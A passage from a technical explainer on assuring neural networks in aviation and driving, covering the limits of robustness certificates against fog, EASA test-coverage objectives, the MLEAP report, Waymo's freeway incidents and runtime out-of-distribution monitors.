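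The image certificates described earlier allow between two and eight steps. A certificate for two steps would cover only fog that replaces about 1% of the light from this scene. If the 3,072 numbers of a small colour image change by 0.2 each, the L2 distance is about 11, while the largest L2 radius in the LipNeXt results for such images was 0.42.

A snowflake in front of the lens may cover only a few pixels, but it can turn them from nearly black to nearly white, which puts the image outside any useful L∞ radius around the original. An unexpected vehicle on the runway changes fewer pixels than fog does, but it changes the correct output.

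Increasing the radius does not solve the problem. Covering the fog in the example would take an L∞ radius of at least 0.35, and changes of that size can turn one handwritten digit into another. A norm measures how much the pixel values change, which is a poor guide to how much the scene changes.

### Does robustness to small changes carry over?

There is little reason to expect that training a network against small perturbations will also make it better at handling fog. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 image classifiers under 213 test conditions. Robustness to artificial changes, such as noise, simulated weather and adversarial attacks, often carried over little or not at all to natural differences between datasets. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in several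 cases but did not close the accuracy gap between datasets.

Training against small perturbations can even make a network less robust to other changes. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found that training with random noise or adversarial attacks made classifiers more robust to fine-grained changes but less robust to changes that vary smoothly across an image, such as fog and reduced contrast. They suggest that such training teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns, which fog alters.

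Both studies are several years old and measured accuracy on test images, so they are only indirect evidence about the networks that researchers certify today. They still give an assessor good reason to demand separate evidence of robustness to fog and snow, however large the certified radius is.

### The number of combinations

Suppose an ODD has ten parameters and engineers divide each into ten ranges, or bins. There are 45 pairs of parameters, and each pair has 100 combinations of bins, which makes 4,500 pairwise cells. Combining all ten parameters gives ten billion cells.

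Under LM-16, EASA asks applicants to confirm that they have evaluated the trained model's performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". For stability, the same objective requires coverage of the whole ODD. Covering all pairs takes few tests, because each test covers many pairs. With ten parameters of ten values each, one test covers 45 of the 4,500 pairs of values, and a standard combinatorial design covers them all in 121 tests.

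The weakness of such tests is easiest to see with three yes-or-no parameters:

| Test | Snow | Low sun | Worn markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

These tests cover every pair of conditions, because any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. But no test combines snow, low sun and worn markings, so a network that misses the runway only when all three occur together passes every test.

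The problem grows with the number of bins. For any three of the ten parameters there are 1,000 combinations, and 121 tests can cover at most 121 of them, so at least 879 remain untested. A network that is stable everywhere but wrong in an untested corner could therefore meet EASA's two criteria.

A proof of global stability makes each test more informative. An engineer could run the alarm network at 100 points, one in the middle of each square of side 0.1. Every input lies within 0.05 of a tested point, so its output differs from the output at that point by at most 0.1. If the engineer also knows how fast the right answer can change, they can use the tests to bound the error everywhere. A network with ten input variables would need ten billion tests at the same spacing.

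### How little a large dataset can cover

DM-08 requires the test dataset to cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", but EASA does not set that level. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, an April 2026 paper from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a strict criterion. Engineers divide the ODD into bins, remove combinations that are impossible or harmless, and require at least one test in each remaining combination.

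The paper applies this to VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Five variables describe an encounter: the relative altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the time until their closest approach and the previous advisory. Dividing these into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 bins, respectively, gives 55.3 million combinations.

Most of the reduction comes from treating two variables as fixed. The scenarios assume that the other aircraft flies level, and the analysis ignores the previous advisory because it does not describe the geometry of the encounter. This leaves 192,000 combinations. Two further rules then use the equations of motion:

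- The first removes altitudes too far apart for a conflict. The aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, and a near collision means a vertical gap below 100 feet. With six seconds left, the aircraft can close 320 feet, so the rule removes gaps above 420 feet.
- The second removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically.

Applying both rules leaves 76,416 combinations. The researchers compared these with 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier simulations, which they had not designed for coverage. The data covered 2,001 of the combinations, or 2.62%. Of the original 192,000 combinations, it covered only 6,455, with an average of about 305 rows each. The size of a dataset is therefore weak evidence of coverage. The method also lists the missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new tests.

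The paper's claim that the reduction preserves all safety-relevant combinations depends heavily on its assumptions. Encounters with a climbing or descending intruder are clearly relevant to safety, but the analysis excludes them before applying the two rules. The second rule is also questionable, because an advisory can turn diverging aircraft back towards each other. Bak and Tran found that the early ACAS Xu networks did this with horizontal advisories.

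For larger systems, the paper suggests also removing very unlikely combinations, if the authority agrees. This would avoid much testing, but corner cases lie among the rare combinations. The paper states that a covered combination shows only that someone tested it. The network may have given the wrong advisory there, and one correct answer does not prove that every other input in the same bin gets one. Even 100% coverage of the bins cannot reveal a parameter missing from the ODD.

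### What the MLEAP project found

EASA commissioned a two-year study of these problems from the MLEAP Consortium, made up of Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), covers three uses: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage in pictures of aircraft, and avoiding mid-air collisions (ACAS Xu).

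The consortium reviewed more than 80 references and identified more than fifteen factors that influence whether a dataset is complete and representative. None of the tools it tested could isolate even a subset of these factors. All gave "fuzzy" information that experts had to interpret, and the consortium concluded that no single method is enough. Its experiments on the speech data produced no helpful results.

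One of the methods is principal component analysis, which projects a dataset onto two or three dimensions so that an expert can look for empty areas. Such projections can hide gaps. For the four tests in the table above, a plot of any two of the three parameters has no empty corner, although half of the eight possible combinations are missing.

The MLEAP Consortium found that engineers can verify most robustness properties only locally, unless the network has few inputs. Statistical methods can be used beyond these local regions, but exhaustive sampling quickly becomes infeasible as the number of dimensions grows. For exploring corner cases, the consortium rates statistical methods as suitable, formal methods as useful in combination with them, and field trials and similar methods as useful only for very specific catastrophic scenarios. It recommends combining several kinds of method.

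These findings date from May 2024, and verifiers have improved since then. The difficulty with completeness is less likely to have gone away, because it comes from the number of possible conditions and from not knowing which ones matter.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Driverless cars show how hard such conditions are to handle, even for a company that knows about them, though this example did not involve a robustness certificate. On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. Another had apparently tried to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers slow or hold back traffic.

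Similar incidents had occurred in May. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that drove past signs announcing closed ramps. According to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area led to that recall of about 4,000 cars. The DMV told KQED that the November incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions prompted by the May incidents.

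The November order covered only California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere, as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where Waymo had offered them. Waymo then announced two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over manual traffic control, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026).

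Roadworks are a known hazard. Under ISO 21448, a closure is a triggering condition, and Waymo knew by June at the latest that closures could set off hazardous behaviour. But closures vary in their signs, cones, vehicles and layout, so a correction that works for the known incidents may not work for the next one. It is unclear from these accounts whether the cars failed to recognise the closures or recognised them and chose the wrong path. A proof about small changes to pixels would not have addressed either error.

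The DMV responded by narrowing the domain. This removes a hazard without any proof about the network, but it also removes the service. EASA also allows the ODD of a machine-learning component to be narrower than the conditions in which the whole system operates. Some other part of the system then has to handle the conditions outside the component's ODD.

### Perturbation sets with a physical meaning

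Instead of allowing every pixel to change a little, engineers can describe a realistic change with a few parameters. In the fog model above, one number s sets how much of the light the fog replaces. For a given picture, each pixel becomes

(1 − s)·p + 0.8·s,

where p is its original value. A verifier can attach this formula to the front of the network and check every s from 0 to 0.5. The perturbation set has a single dimension, so splitting it into smaller pieces is practical even for a large image. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's global method already handles some changes of this kind, such as brightening and rotation.

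Such a set can include very large changes. At (0.8, 0.2), the alarm network has a maximal safe radius of 0.15 in the L∞ norm. If the second sensor fails and may report anything from 0 to 1, the output is the larger of 0.8 + x2 and 1.6, so it never falls below 1.6 and the alarm stays on. This certificate covers changes in x2 of up to 0.8, over five times the radius. It would not hold if the first sensor failed instead, because a reading of x1 = 0 would lower the output to 0.2.

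The guarantee depends on how realistic the formula is. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so a single value of s for the whole picture is wrong. Engineers can add parameters for distance, but each one makes the proof harder. The certificate also remains local to the pictures they start from, and it covers only conditions, such as fog, that someone has anticipated and written a formula for.

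### Searching for dangerous scenarios

Search directs testing towards failures instead of sampling conditions at random. For example, Bak and Tran's backward analysis of the early ACAS Xu networks quickly found near collisions that random simulation mostly missed.

When such a backward search is impractical, engineers can search statistically. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* describes work by Höhndorf and colleagues, who model how ODD parameters depend on one another and use subset simulation to estimate the probability of failure. Subset simulation works in stages, much like the multilevel splitting described earlier. The dependence model keeps the search away from implausible combinations, such as heavy snow at 30 °C.

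A failure found in simulation is useful evidence if engineers can reproduce it on the real system. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, unless it is exhaustive, because it may have missed a failure. The simulator also limits what a search can find. If its designers never modelled volcanic ash, no search will show how ash affects the network.

### Monitors, their error rates and their own assurance

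A runtime monitor checks each input during operation and rejects those the network should not handle. EASA asks applicants to write requirements for monitoring the ODD and for detecting OOD inputs, which are different tasks. An ODD monitor compares measured conditions with the declared ranges, so for the alarm network it would reject x1 = −1. An OOD detector estimates whether an input resembles the training data, often using statistics or another neural network.

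A network's own confidence is a poor way to detect unanticipated inputs. At x = 8, the logistic classifier gives a wrong answer with almost full confidence, and its confidence would be higher still for stranger inputs. The frozen sensors' readings would pass both a range check and a comparison with the training data, because (0.5, 0.5) is an ordinary pair of readings. A monitor that looks at several moments could detect that the readings have stopped changing, but only if its designers thought of that failure.

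Error rates that sound low can be unacceptable in operation. Researchers often set an OOD detector to accept 95% of ordinary inputs and then report how many OOD inputs it lets through. For a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, rejecting the other 5% would mean 5,400 needless rejections an hour. Requiring several rejections in a row would reduce that number, but by less than one might expect, because consecutive pictures are similar.

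Strange inputs are also rare, which makes this worse. Suppose one picture in 10,000 is strange, and a better monitor rejects 95% of strange pictures and only 1% of ordinary ones. In a million pictures, it would reject 95 strange ones and 9,999 ordinary ones. More than 99% of its warnings would be false, and a pilot might well learn to ignore them.

The share of strange inputs that a monitor catches is also hard to measure. EASA describes a framework, from its work with Daedalean, in which a function checks whether a whole dataset is in distribution. The function should return a high probability if it is and a low one if it isn't. Engineers can test this without labelling the data, but they have to choose the out-of-distribution examples, so they can't measure in advance how often a monitor will catch inputs nobody anticipated. For example, a monitor that detects 99% of the foggy pictures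 in a test may miss every picture with ash on the runway.

A monitor needs assurance too, so adding one may only move the problem. This is a minor concern for a simple range check, because engineers can write requirements for its few comparisons, trace them to the code and test them under DO-178C. It is a much greater concern for a learned OOD detector, which has its own training data and decision boundary and may itself be sensitive to small perturbations.

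A monitor also helps less if it fails on the same inputs as the network. Suppose a network errs on one picture in 1,000, and a monitor missed 1% of the strange pictures in its tests. Multiplying the two rates gives one undetected error in 100,000 pictures. But if both learned from the same pictures and fail on the same kinds of input, the monitor could miss most of the network's errors, and the rate of undetected errors could stay close to one in 1,000. A monitor that uses a different sensor, such as radar alongside a camera, is less likely to fail when the network does.

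The system also needs a safe response when the monitor rejects an input. A landing aid can hand over to the pilot if enough time remains before touchdown. A driverless car has no driver to take over, and stopping immediately could leave it in a live traffic lane or among construction workers. Engineers have to show that the fallback is safe in the same conditions that triggered it. For example, detecting fog that disables the camera does not make the vehicle safe if the fallback also needs a clear view.
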